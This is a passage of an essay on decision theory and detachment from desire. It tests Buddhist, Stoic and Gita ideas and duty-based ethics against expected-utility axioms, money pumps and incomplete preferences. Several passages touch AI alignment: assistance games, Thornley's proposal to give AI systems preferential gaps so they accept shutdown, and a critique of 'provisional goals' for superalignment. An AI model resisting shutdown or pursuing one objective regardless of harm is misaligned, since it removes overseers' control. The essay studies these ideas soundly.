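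Until recently researchers could solve assistance games only in very simple settings, because the robot has to plan ahead while considering a huge number of possible goals, and it needs a realistic model of how people behave. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell, made progress on both problems in *AssistanceZero* (2025). In their game, set in Minecraft, an assistant helps someone build a structure without being told which of more than $10^{400}$ possible structures the person wants. They trained a neural network to predict the person's actions and rewards, and combined it with planning by search. Their assistant did better than those trained by imitation or standard reinforcement learning, and it reduced the number of actions human participants needed to finish their buildings, though a goal in Minecraft is much easier to write down than a person's wishes about her life.

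A deeper objection concerns the $u_h$ themselves. The formula assumes that the owner has some utility function and that the robot just doesn't know which. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions this assumption, arguing that utility functions neglect the possibility that some human values are incommensurable, meaning they can't be compared on a common scale. The owner may have no preference between keeping her mother's letters and having room for a child's bed, and she might still have none if the bed were slightly better. If so, her preferences are incomplete, and no utility function the robot could consider would represent them.

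## What detachment from desire could mean in decision theory

Someone who can't rank her mother's letters against a child's bed has incomplete preferences. A person who has let go of desire might have incomplete preferences about nearly everything, in which case no single utility function would represent her preferences. Letting go could also mean several other things, and Buddhist, Stoic and Hindu writers don't all recommend the same one.

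### Craving, preferred indifferents and the fruits of action

In what Buddhists regard as his first discourse, the Buddha traces suffering to *taṇhā*, a Pali word that literally means "thirst" and is usually translated as "craving". This includes craving for non-existence as well as for existence, so longing to be rid of everything does not end suffering. Hershock (2025) explains in *A Buddhist Perspective on AI* that nirvana simply means "blowing out" the causes of suffering by cultivating wisdom and compassion.

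The early texts also have a wider word for wanting, *chanda*. It probably covers wanting of any kind, which is good or bad depending on its object and on how one holds it. A monk who practises right effort arouses *chanda* to drop unwholesome states of mind and develop wholesome ones, but in one discourse the Buddha tells a village headman that *chanda* is the root of suffering. The texts therefore don't fully fit the division many modern teachers make between bad craving (*taṇhā*) and good intention (*chanda*).

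In another early discourse, the Buddha's disciple Ānanda tells a brahmin named Uṇṇābha that monks train in order to abandon desire, and that they use desire to do so. Uṇṇābha objects that nobody could ever finish such a task. Ānanda asks whether he had wanted to come to the park where they are talking, and whether that desire subsided when he arrived. Uṇṇābha agrees that it did. Scholars still argue about this. A. L. Herman offered a solution to the "paradox of desire" in 1979, and Wayne Alt replied a year later that there is no paradox to solve.

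In Ānanda's answer, Uṇṇābha has stopped striving to reach the park, but presumably he still prefers being there to being on the road. A utility function represents only the preference, so it can stay the same when his striving ends.

The Stoics held that only virtue is good and only vice is bad. Health, wealth and even life are "indifferent", because people can use them well or badly and don't need them to be happy. Yet most Stoics called health and wealth *preferred* indifferents, which a wise person will choose over sickness and poverty when virtue allows. Aristo of Chios, a pupil of the school's founder, rejected this ranking. He compared the wise person to a good actor, who can play King Agamemnon or the lowly Thersites equally well.

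In the *Bhagavad Gita*, the warrior Arjuna refuses to fight a battle against his own relatives. Krishna tells him that his concern is with action alone, never with its fruits, but that he must not cling to inaction either. Most interpreters think Krishna forbids only a certain kind of desire, while Christopher Framarin argued in 2006 that he forbids all desire. Gandhi wrote that renouncing the fruit "in no way means indifference to the result", since one has to know what result to expect and how to bring it about.

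### Indifference to everything

An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. If we assign every outcome a utility of 5, every gamble has an expected utility of 5. Total indifference therefore has an expected-utility representation, but the utility function can't guide the agent's choices.

Aristo comes closest to recommending a constant utility function, and Cicero's Stoic spokesman objects that on Aristo's view wisdom would have no function. A constant utility function fits Buddhism badly. Hershock lists ending the suffering of all sentient beings among the commitments that Buddhist traditions share, and an agent with a constant utility function would be indifferent to whether they suffered.

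Indifference to one's *own* fortunes is different from indifference to everything. Suppose a nun cares about what happens to everyone else but not about whether she herself is comfortable or cold. Her utility stays the same if we change only her own lot, but it rises when other people suffer less. This utility function still ranks many of her options. For example, it ranks eating above starving, because she could do little for others if she were starving.

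### Having no preference

The Chinese Buddhist poem *Xinxin ming* opens by claiming that the great way isn't difficult for those who avoid picking and choosing. A person could do this by being indifferent between the options or by declining to compare them at all, and these two attitudes have different consequences.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) distinguishes indifference from what he calls a preferential gap by testing whether a small improvement to one option settles the choice. Suppose someone has no preference between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills. If a dollar is added to one pot, she will prefer that pot, so she was indifferent before. But if she has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may well leave her with no preference, and in that case she has a preferential gap.

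Suppose a monk can spend the year teaching 30 children to read (A) or nursing the sick in a hill village (B), and he has no preference between them. He would rather teach 30 children than 29 (A-minus), but he also has no preference between teaching 29 and nursing. No single utility function can represent these preferences. It would have to give A and B the same number, since he prefers neither, and give A-minus a lower number than A. A-minus would then have a lower number than B, which would mean that he prefers nursing to teaching 29, but he has no such preference.

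This is a failure of completeness, which the economist Robert Aumann called "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, in a remark that *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes. In 1962 Aumann showed that, under suitable conditions, one function can still agree with every preference such an agent has. But it also ranks the pairs that the agent leaves unranked, so nobody could recover the gaps from it. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) got the gaps back by using a *set* of functions. If an agent's preferences satisfy the other axioms in a suitable form, there is a set such that the agent finds one gamble at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. Two functions are enough for the monk:

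| | Teach 30 (A) | Teach 29 (A-minus) | Nurse (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Second function | 4 | 3 | 8 |

Both functions put A above A-minus, so he prefers it. They disagree about nursing, so he has no preference there.

The result carries over to agents who have to supply their own probabilities. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau dropped completeness from a standard system of axioms for such agents and got a convex set of expected utilities. The 2026 paper gets a similar result for agents who bet on quantum measurements, where the family of functions is in general uncountable.

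Many economists would deny that the monk has a gap in his preferences, because they define preference by choice. If he goes to nurse in the hill village when he could have taught, they would say he prefers nursing. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that this framework assumes completeness and so rules out options that an agent can't compare. The data that developers use to align AI systems with human values reflects the same assumption. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the people who supply this data generally have to pick one of two answers, even when they can't compare them, and have no way to report this. A fully rational person can then look irrational, because her forced answers don't fit a single ranking.

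The small-improvement test works only if the agent counts something as an improvement, so it can't distinguish total indifference from a complete lack of comparisons between options. Someone with no preferences could be described by one constant utility function or by the set of all utility functions, and would choose the same way in either case. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out which conditions of rationality the test needs to reveal incompleteness. They also argue that the gaps in preference it reveals need not make rational choice impossible.

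### The money pump against preferential gaps

A critic can still argue that gaps in preferences can lead to worse outcomes. Suppose the monk has a place at the school with 30 pupils. Someone offers him the nursing post in exchange, and since he doesn't prefer teaching, he may accept. He is then offered a class of 29 in exchange for the nursing post, and since he doesn't prefer nursing, he may accept that too. Although he knew from the beginning what the offers would be, he ends up with A-minus when he could have kept A, so one fewer child learns to read and nobody gains anything he cares about.

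Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump because in the usual version the victim pays a little money each time around. Thornley credits this one to Ruth Chang (1997) and to Johan Gustafsson (2022), whose book *Money-Pump Arguments* defends each of the axioms in this way.

But the monk's preferences don't make him take both trades. Thornley proposes that he follow a policy of never choosing an option he considers worse than one he has already turned down. After giving up the class of 30, he will therefore refuse the class of 29 and stay with the sick.

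Thornley argues that the policy can't make the monk act against his own preferences, provided his strict preferences are transitive, he knows what offers are coming, and he can predict what he'll do later. Suppose he has turned down A and must now choose between X and Y. The policy could make him act against his preferences only if it ruled out X for being worse than A and so made him take Y, which is worse than X. But then, by transitivity, Y is also worse than A. Since both options are worse than A, he would have kept A if he had looked ahead.

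Gustafsson replied that the policy gives the monk no reason he can use at the second choice. His options there are nursing and a class of 29, and neither is better than the other. It should no longer matter to him that he could once have had a class of 30. Gustafsson's argument depends on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* spells out this principle and takes it to mean that agents have no memory. That's a little unfair, since an agent could remember everything and still think that only the future matters to what it should do. But the principle does mean that the monk's memory of what he gave up can't give him a reason to refuse.

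The example of the mother with one treat and two children raised the same issue. Machina thought she could refuse a second toss because Benjamin had already had his chance, and Broome included that history in the outcomes. The monk can take either approach. If he treats "29 pupils after giving up 30" as a different outcome from "29 pupils", he can prefer nursing to it, and his policy becomes an ordinary preference. This fills the gap in his preferences only for that history, because if he had never been offered 30, he would still have no preference between nursing and a class of 29.

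Gustafsson also appeals to a principle of precaution. Roughly, an agent shouldn't enter a situation that might leave it worse off and can't leave it better off. I don't find this very persuasive against the monk, because if he can trust himself to refuse the class of 29, he has little to be cautious about.

The remedy works only if the monk, however detached, keeps track of the options he has passed up. If forgone options no longer counted for anything, he could leave a class of 30 pupils for the hill village, then leave the village for a class of 29, and see nothing wrong with either step. But he can remember the class of 30 without longing for it.

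*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) turns the policy into a general rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the agent identifies the plans its preferences make acceptable at that point. It may pick any of them that was not worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier choice. At the start, the monk can keep the class of 30, switch to nursing and stay there, or switch twice. Switching twice is worse than keeping the class, so he rejects that plan, and the rule still excludes it once he is nursing. Petersen proves that agents who follow the rule avoid sure losses and don't miss sure gains. For agents who look ahead and reason backwards from the end, this holds even when they are uncertain what will happen.

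Another worry is that the rule gradually gives the agent complete preferences. Once the monk is nursing and refuses the class of 29, he behaves just like someone who ranks nursing higher. Petersen compares him to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it was still free to go for the water. Petersen proves that when the agent didn't foresee its later choices, the gaps in its preferences don't close at all if no new options appear. If new options do appear, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far the gaps can close. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replied that the rule just makes all the gaps close at the first step, when the agent picks its plan.

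I think both are partly right. After the first choice, an observer can fit a utility function to what the monk does. But the function fits only that run of choices, and on another occasion he could take the teaching post without having changed his mind. This matters for Thornley's proposal, which Petersen set out to defend, that designers give an AI system preferential gaps so that it willingly shuts down when someone presses a button. The proposal works only if the gaps persist however many choices the system makes.

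The more recent dispute is about gambles. Suppose a coin has already landed and the monk must open one of two sealed letters. The left letter sends him to teach if the coin fell heads and to nurse if it fell tails, and the right letter does the reverse. Someone then improves both posts in the left letter by adding one child to the class and one patient to his care. Should he open the left letter?

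If the coin fell heads, the left letter offers him a class of 31 and the right one offers the ordinary nursing post, and he has no preference between these. If it fell tails, he has no preference either. So he knows that, whichever way the coin fell, he wouldn't prefer what is in the left letter. Yet the left letter gives him the same chances of better posts. Suppose the extra child and the extra patient are each worth 1 on both of his utility functions. The left letter then has a higher expected utility on both, with 8.5 against 7.5 on the first and 7 against 6 on the second.

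Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the monk must prefer the left letter. They rebut two standard arguments that he may take either, one of which appeals to what he would think with full information. If they are right, having no preference between two ways of life doesn't excuse anyone from choosing carefully between gambles on them. Anyone who represents the monk's preferences by a set of functions has to agree that he must prefer the left letter, since every function in the set gives it the higher number.

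Accepting incomplete preferences also weakens the case for the other axioms. Thornley notes that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can therefore ignore them. It must still avoid cyclic preferences, because *Money-Pump Arguments* has another argument against those that doesn't assume completeness.

### Virtue before everything else

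A Stoic who puts virtue absolutely first can have complete preferences. She ranks health above sickness, and virtue above any amount of health. But her preferences violate a different axiom, continuity, which *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) explains as the requirement that preferences shift smoothly as probabilities change.

An agent might care about health but refuse to accept any chance of acting badly for its sake. She prefers acting well and being healthy to acting well and being ill, and prefers both to acting badly and being healthy. Continuity requires some gamble between the best and worst of these outcomes to be exactly as good for her as the middle one. But she ranks any gamble with a chance of acting badly, however small, below acting well and being ill. If that chance is zero, she is certain to get the best outcome, which she prefers to the middle one. No probability makes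 her indifferent, so her preferences violate continuity.

She can still follow an exact rule, comparing the probability of acting well first and using expected health only to break ties. The rule amounts to an ordered list of two utility functions, and it satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence. The mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out the general theory of such lists in 1954. In the same year, the economist Gerard Debreu explained why no single real number per gamble can replace the list. Each probability of acting well would need its own stretch of the number line, to fit in better and worse health. Since the stretches can't overlap and each contains at least one fraction, there would have to be at least as many fractions as probabilities between 0 and 1, but there are fewer.

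Cicero's *On Ends* is unclear on whether the Stoics gave virtue absolute priority over health. Their spokesman compares bodily advantages beside virtue to a drop of honey in the Aegean Sea, which suggests a very large but finite difference in value. If acting well is worth a million times as much as health, then acting well in good health could have a utility of 1,000,001, acting well while ill 1,000,000, and acting badly in good health 1. These preferences satisfy continuity, but a sick person who held them would accept any risk of acting badly smaller than one in a million in order to get well. The same spokesman also says that the value of virtue differs in kind and not in degree, which sounds like absolute priority.

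If someone gives acting well absolute priority over health, her health can't affect a choice between options that differ by even a billionth in the chance of acting well. Exact ties are rare in life, so she would hardly ever choose anything for the sake of her health, whereas the Stoics expected a wise person to do so routinely. One possible reply is that acting well is always up to us, so nobody ever has to trade a small chance of vice against anything. The gambles over which her preferences violate continuity would then never come up, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still requires preferences over them.

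Another way out is to say that acting well just consists in choosing sensibly among things like health and wealth. On this kind of view, the wise person considers only such things when deciding what to do, and her virtue lies in how she decides. This view needs no list, because an ordinary utility function over health and wealth could describe her choices. Tad Brennan's *The Stoic Life* (2005) discusses this kind of view alongside the kind on which the wise person pursues health and wealth as far as virtue permits.

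### Acting without attachment to results

An ordinary utility function can also represent Krishna's advice to Arjuna, as long as outcomes include what the agent does and not only what happens afterwards. Each outcome is then a pair of an action and its result, such as "Arjuna fights as a warrior should, and loses". If Arjuna cares only about the action, outcomes in which he does his duty have utility 1 and all others have utility 0, whoever wins. He then ranks gambles by the probability that he does his duty.

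This works if duty is a fixed rule that depends on who Arjuna is, and Krishna does appeal to his duties as a warrior. But many duties can't be done well without attending to results. Cicero's speaker gives a Stoic example, an archer whose aim is to do everything he can to shoot straight. In the speaker's terms, hitting the target is something for the archer to select but not to desire.

Suppose the archer is defending a village. He has a 70 per cent chance of hitting the attacker if he aims carefully and a 40 per cent chance if he shoots quickly. An archer attached to results assigns a utility of 1 to a hit and 0 to a miss, so his expected utility is 0.7 for careful aim and 0.4 for a quick shot. A detached archer cares only about how well he shoots. But he judges a way of shooting by its chance of hitting, so he assigns 0.7 to careful aim and 0.4 to a quick shot, whether or not the arrow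 hits. Both archers therefore aim carefully. They would also agree about waiting for the wind to drop or buying a better bow, because the utility the detached archer assigns to an action always equals the attached archer's expected utility for it.

The two archers differ only after the arrow has left the bow. If it misses, the attached archer has 0 instead of the 1 he might have had, while the detached archer still has his 0.7. On Gandhi's reading of the Gita, giving up the fruits of action may involve nothing more than this. It would really change a person's life without changing how she ranks her options. Framarin's reading, on which Krishna forbids all desires, isn't obviously incompatible with this, because ranking one action above another need not involve desire in his sense.

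Chrysippus, the third head of the Stoic school, went further in a remark that Epictetus reports. As long as he doesn't know what is coming, he will choose what is natural, such as health. If he knew he was fated to be ill, he would want to be ill. He explains that god made him inclined to select natural things, which suggests that selecting well is what matters to him, as it does to the archer. If he wanted only for events to go as fate has arranged, every outcome would get the same utility, because for a Stoic everything goes as fate has arranged, and he would have no reason to take his medicine.

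### Goals held lightly

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, propose that AI systems have a kind of detachment from their own goals. The idea comes from the Mahayana Buddhist doctrine of emptiness, which holds that nothing, including goals, beliefs and the self, has an intrinsic, unchanging essence. They want a system to treat its utility functions and beliefs as provisional, and to infer that it can never reach a "true" or "final" outcome. Otherwise, they fear, it may pursue one objective regardless of the harm, like a climber so set on reaching the summit of Everest that he steps over an injured man.

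They express the idea in active inference, a theory from neuroscience on which an agent perceives and acts so as to reduce the mismatch between its model of the world and what it observes. The agent minimises

$$F = \int q(s)\,\bigl[\log q(s) - \alpha \log p(s) - \log p(o \mid s)\bigr]\,ds.$$

Here $p(s)$ is the agent's prior probability for each state $s$, $p(o|s)$ is the probability of its observation $o$ in that state, and $q(s)$ is the probability it ends up assigning to $s$. With the new factor $\alpha$, minimising $F$ makes $q(s)$ proportional to $p(o|s)\,p(s)^{\alpha}$, so a lower $\alpha$ makes the agent rely less on its prior.

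Suppose an agent is 90 per cent confident in one of two hypotheses and 10 per cent confident in the other, and then sees evidence that is four times as likely on the second. With $\alpha = 1$, the agent does ordinary Bayesian updating and still gives the first hypothesis about 69 per cent. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the prior odds shrink from 9:1 to 3:1, so the agent gives the first hypothesis only about 43 per cent and now favours the second.

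That is a clear account of holding a *belief* lightly, but Laukkonen and colleagues want $\alpha$ to loosen goals as well. Active inference also represents goals as priors. The agent treats the outcomes it wants as probable and acts to make them happen. If we take the logarithm of such a prior as the agent's utility, then raising the prior to the power $\alpha$ multiplies the utility by $\alpha$. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number never changes which gambles the agent prefers. An agent that maximises expected utility would therefore pursue paperclips exactly as before with $\alpha$ at 0.5 or at 0.01, and at 0 it would be indifferent to everything.

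Lowering $\alpha$ does matter if the agent chooses partly at random, because it will then pick lower-ranked options more often. It also matters if the agent has another aim that keeps its full strength, such as curiosity or concern for people. An agent that cares less about paperclips and just as much about people will more often choose people's interests over paperclips. That is an improvement, but the agent still has an ordinary utility function, with a smaller weight on paperclips. Similarly, the climber can stop for the injured man without having provisional goals, as long as he cares enough about him.

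Emptiness also may not call for low confidence. Nāgārjuna, the philosopher who gave the doctrine its classic form, argued that things can work and change only because they are empty. On a common reading of him, a table lacks any intrinsic nature, but one can still be quite sure that it's there. A bodhisattva could likewise regard the goal of freeing all beings as empty and still pursue it wholeheartedly.

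Holding a goal provisionally might instead mean being uncertain about one's utility function, as Russell's robot with the box of letters is. That robot is still an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, and it can be uncertain because it has yet to find out what its owner wants. But an agent that accepts emptiness as Laukkonen and colleagues describe it doesn't expect to find a true or final goal. They also suggest letting the agent learn how strongly to commit to its priors. That makes sense for beliefs, because observations can count against them, but it's harder to see what observation could count against a goal unless the agent judges goals by some further standard.

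One might say instead that the agent's goals are indeterminate. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, also by Gustafsson, distinguishes this from incompleteness. The monk with a gap definitely lacks a preference between teaching and nursing. If his preferences were indeterminate, he might have a complete ranking with no fact about which one it is. Gustafsson argues that the money pump for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, but works if they may be indeterminate and must be complete. An agent with indeterminate goals would then have no gaps that could help it escape the argument.

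Another of Laukkonen and colleagues' principles, boundless care, could serve as the further standard. It is an orientation towards reducing suffering everywhere, and they add it partly because emptiness might not ensure good motives. If the agent revises its other goals whenever they get in the way of reducing suffering, then reducing suffering is its final goal and the others are means to it. An expected-utility function could represent that agent, but its goal of reducing suffering would not be provisional. If care is provisional too, the agent may still have a utility function today but a different one next year, and it can't use today's function to judge which changes to welcome unless that function also ranks futures in which its goals are different.

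## Duty, commitment and what a representation leaves out

Many selfless agents can be represented by a utility function if the outcomes are described to include the features they care about. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen argued that a single ranking of options still contains too little information about a person. It doesn't show whether someone helps because other people's suffering hurts her or because she thinks she should.

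### Sympathy and commitment

Sen uses the example of torture to distinguish sympathy from commitment. If hearing about the torture of others makes you sick, you feel sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel any worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you have a commitment. Sen thought that acting from sympathy is egoistic in an important sense, because relieving the other person's pain also relieves your own. If you act from commitment, you may knowingly choose what leaves you worse off.

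Sen also tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains that this is unfair. Asked which he would have taken, he says the small one, and the second boy replies that he has no reason to complain, since that is the one he got. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoys seeing his friend with the large one, he has lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would have taken it out of good manners and been sorry to miss the large one. So we can't infer what would make him better off from what he would choose.

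Sen concluded that one ranking can't represent a person's interests, her idea of what she should do and her actual choices all at once. He wanted a richer structure that includes metarankings, which are rankings of preference rankings. For example, a smoker may rank a cigarette above no cigarette while ranking a non-smoker's preferences above her own.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in 2005 that Sen's distinction is sound but doesn't require us to say that people act against their preferences. On his account, people's preferences reflect how they rank options by everything they think matters, including manners and duties. So the first boy prefers to take the small apple, although the large one would be better for him, and he is angry because his friend was rude.

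Hausman's usage fits von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem better, since the theorem concerns only how an agent ranks gambles, not why. But the reasons behind a ranking can matter when new options appear. Suppose two people give the same amount to famine relief, one from sympathy and the other from commitment. If a pill could stop them from feeling distressed about the famine, the first might take it and keep her money, while the second would have no reason to. An observer who saw only their donations would assign them the same utility function.

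### Turning duties into outcomes

Good manners can also make it impossible to rank the apples. Suppose the first boy's rule is to take the largest apple he can without taking the largest on offer. He takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but the small apple when offered only a medium and a small one. The first choice ranks medium above small, and the second reverses that ranking. Sen discussed a similar case, with slices of cake, in 1993.

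As with Diamond's coin toss, we can repair the ranking by re-describing the outcomes. Give the apples utilities of 3, 2 and 1, and subtract 5 whenever he takes the largest on offer. In the first choice, the apples then score −2, 2 and 1, so he takes the medium one. In the second, the medium apple scores −3 and the small apple scores 1, so he takes the small one.

Moral philosophers call the general strategy consequentializing, after consequentialism, the view that an act is right if no alternative has a better outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* illustrates it with a theory on which acts are right when they accord with God's will, which is that we keep the Ten Commandments. A consequentialist can reach the same verdicts by ranking every outcome in which the agent breaks a commandment below every outcome in which she doesn't.

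Oddie and Milne (1991), in *Act and value*, asked which moral theories can be represented in terms of expected value. Peterson (2008), in *The Asymmetry Argument*, holds that every moral theory can be represented this way, and he lists Oddie and Milne among the philosophers who have defended similar views. He objects that earlier methods either only ranked acts or relied on technical assumptions that many non-consequentialists reject. In his example, Brutus could murder Caesar (0), put him in prison (1) or kindly ask him to resign (2), and the numbers rank these acts without measuring how much better one is than another. Expected utilities require such a measure, which Peterson tries to supply with a theorem of the psychologist Duncan Luce and a probabilistic account of obligation.

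Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, sets risk aside and proves exactly where the strategy stops working. He treats a moral theory as a rule that takes an agent $i$ and a finite set $A$ of possible worlds she could bring about, and returns the set $R_i(A)$ of worlds she may choose. Following the theory amounts to maximising exactly one complete ranking of worlds if and only if the theory meets three conditions:

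- Agent neutrality: $R_i(A) = R_j(A)$ for any two agents $i$ and $j$.
- No moral dilemmas: $R_i(A)$ is never empty.
- Dominance: if an agent may choose $x$ but not $y$ in one situation where she could choose either, then she may not choose $y$ in any other situation where $x$ is available.

We recover the ranking by comparing worlds in pairs. World $y$ ranks at least as high as $x$ if the agent may choose $y$ when those two are the only options. Because there are no dilemmas, the agent may always choose at least one of the two, so every pair can be ranked. Dominance and the absence of dilemmas together rule out cycles. Agent neutrality makes the ranking the same for everyone.

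Like the boy's manners, a theory designed for altruists violates dominance. Ordinary utilitarianism forbids you to give up a large benefit so that a stranger can have a smaller one. Ted Sider's self-other utilitarianism allows it, because an act is right if it is either best for everyone in total or best for everyone except the agent. Suppose you can give a treat to both yourself and a stranger, only to the stranger, or only to yourself. You may choose either of the first two options but not the last. If you can no longer treat both of you, however, you may keep the only treat, because the total is the same whoever gets it. No single ranking permits exactly these choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how consequentialists use two rankings instead, forbidding an act only if some alternative ranks higher on both.

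Brown's result concerns theories of what everyone may do, so it counts less against representing one dutiful person's values with a utility function. She needs only her own ranking, whether or not others share it, and she will still do something even if every option would be wrong. But her choices can still violate dominance, as the boy's do, unless we re-describe the outcomes.

### One killing to prevent two

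Suppose Hans can kill one innocent person, and if he doesn't, Franz and Jens will each kill one. Hans refuses. The table shows three utility functions he might have.

| What the function counts | Hans kills one | Franz and Jens each kill one | Choice with this function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | −1 | −2 | Kill |
| Killings, whoever commits them | −1 | −2 | Kill |
| Killings, with Hans's own counting tenfold | −10 | −2 | Refuse |

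Hans's utility function has to include who does the killing. If it only treats killing as a bad outcome in itself, two killings are worse than one. The philosopher Robert Nozick called that approach a "utilitarianism of rights" and argued that it misses the point of having rights.

This makes it hard for everyone to share his ranking. Suppose Franz and Jens face the same choice as Hans, so that each could kill to prevent the other two from killing. Write $H$ for "only Hans kills", $FJ$ for "only Franz and Jens kill", and so on. If none of them may kill, and an extra killing always makes things worse, then a shared ranking must satisfy

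$$J \succ FJ \succ H \succ HF \succ J,$$

where $\succ$ means "is better than". The first and third steps say that an extra killing is worse. The second forbids Hans to kill, and the fourth forbids Jens. But this ranking goes in a circle. Each man can have a function that gives extra weight to his own killings, but a single function can't serve all three.

*Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* offers a way around this by distinguishing outcomes according to how the agent thinks of them. Lois Lane, who has enough battery for one call, should ring Superman rather than Clark Kent, even though the same man would come. To her these are different outcomes. In the same way, Hans's "I kill" is a different outcome from "Hans kills", and it is an outcome only for him. All three men can then put "I kill" at the bottom of one shared ranking without contradiction, because none of them has to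 compare another man's "I kill" with anything.

Hans may gain nothing by refusing, so his goal isn't egoistic in the sense of concerning his own welfare. But it does refer to him, since he wants to avoid being the one who kills.

The function may also have to include when a killing happens. Suppose Hans knows that unless he kills one person today, he will kill two tomorrow. Under the last function in the table, killing today scores −10 and waiting scores −20, so killing today ranks higher. Someone who thinks each act of killing is forbidden will still refuse. To represent him, the function must give the extra weight only to killings he commits *now*, and tomorrow he would need a new function. A commenter on *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* made this point about lying and concluded that there is no stable "Kantian utility function". Another replied that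 the same function can serve at every moment if the person is certain never to lie, because he would then never have to trade one lie against another. That is true, but few people could be that certain.

There is a further problem with how much a killing should weigh. With a weight of 10, Hans would kill one person to prevent eleven killings. If his refusal is absolute, no finite weight seems large enough, and putting the duty strictly first violates continuity, as it did for the Stoic who would accept no risk of acting badly. It would also stop him from taking tiny risks that most people accept. Suppose he would shoot a gunman to save one life, although there is a one-in-a-million chance that he has the wrong man. If a life saved is worth 1 and killing an innocent person costs $K$, then

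$$1 - \frac{K}{1{,}000{,}000} > 0,$$

so $K$ is less than a million. He should then be willing to kill an innocent person for certain in order to save a million others.

We could avoid that result by letting each additional life count for less, so that saving any number of people is never worth more than, say, 100. With $K$ at 1,000, Hans would still shoot the gunman, and he would never do something certain to kill an innocent person. But he would care very little about the millionth life, even when he could save it without doing anything wrong. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, sets out five requirements for a model of absolute duties under risk and argues that none of the four leading models meets them all. His alternative gives outcomes a separate "duty value" and uses it to rule out some acts.

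Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010) conclude in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions* that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of non-consequentialist theories, but that other versions fit less easily, so decision theory isn't necessarily neutral between ethical views. They add that even if a model picks out the right acts, it may remain open whether it captures the motivation behind the theory. Hans might say that he refuses because the victim has a right to live, but an equally large aversion to blood would produce the same −10.

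### When any behaviour fits

If we may add who acted, when, and what else was on offer, it is hard to see why we should stop before each outcome is a complete history of the world. But then some utility function fits any behaviour at all. Rohin Shah, a researcher in AI safety, made this argument in 2018 with examples that include a robot that just twitches. Let $\pi$ be a policy, which specifies what the agent does after every possible course of events, and define

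$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every act in history } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ specifies,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ is certain to get 1, the maximum. Ranking gambles on histories by the expected value of $U$ also satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The twitching robot therefore maximises expected utility, with a function that gives 1 to histories in which it twitches at the right times. A commenter on the essay about moral theories called a similar construction true but irrelevant.

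*General purpose intelligence*, an essay defending the orthogonality thesis, uses the construction. It notes that any agent that makes finitely many decisions can be seen as maximising some utility function, and that many systems of duty amount to a function that gives 1 if the agent always decides correctly and 0 otherwise. This lets us write every goal in the same notation, but we can't use the function to predict anything, because we have to know what the agent will do before we can write it down. The function that gives Hans's own killings ten times the weight of other people's does allow predictions. We could estimate the weight from a few of his choices, and then predict that he will refuse to kill one person to prevent nine killings but agree if it would prevent eleven.

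The claim that an agent maximises expected utility has content only if something limits which features count as part of an outcome. John Broome, who counted unfairness as such a feature, proposed in *Weighing Goods* that two outcomes are different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. A pain on Tuesday is then the same outcome as an equal pain on Wednesday, other things being equal, and a man who prefers one to the other can't answer a charge of inconsistency by citing the day. The drawback is that we need a view about what is worth caring about before we can apply the axioms. We will count Hans's preferences as inconsistent if we think it doesn't matter who does the killing, but not if we think it does.

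Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How It Matters*, represent a moral theory by stating which properties of the options matter in each context and how they matter. This is a less demanding restriction, since the properties can be any that are relevant under the theory. But once we have fixed the properties, two options that share all of them must receive the same treatment, and a theory can violate this requirement.

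One can also fix the outcomes in advance and require that nothing else affect the agent's choices. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* defines a consequentialist agent as one whose behaviour depends only on the probabilities that its available acts give to the outcomes. That definition still includes some strange agents, such as one that picks the act whose expected value is closest to 12. But if the outcomes are just numbers of deaths, Hans isn't a consequentialist in this sense. He might divert a rockslide from two people towards one but refuse to kill one person to stop two killings, although both are choices between one death and two.

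Whether Hans has a utility function therefore depends on how outcomes are described. Researchers who report that a selfless person maximises expected utility should say which features of outcomes they allowed in the description, and preferably decide on those features before looking at the person's choices.

Re-description also makes the theorem harder to apply. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed preferences among all gambles on the outcomes. If one outcome is "the boy takes the medium apple and leaves a larger one", then for the theorem to apply he must rank gambles that could produce this outcome even when there is no larger apple to leave. We might ask him how he ranks such gambles, but we could never watch him choose between them. Brown's model has a related difficulty because it includes impossible choices, such as the choice never to have existed. He admits that this is unrealistic,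 though he thinks we can make some sense of such choices.

### A function too complex to hold

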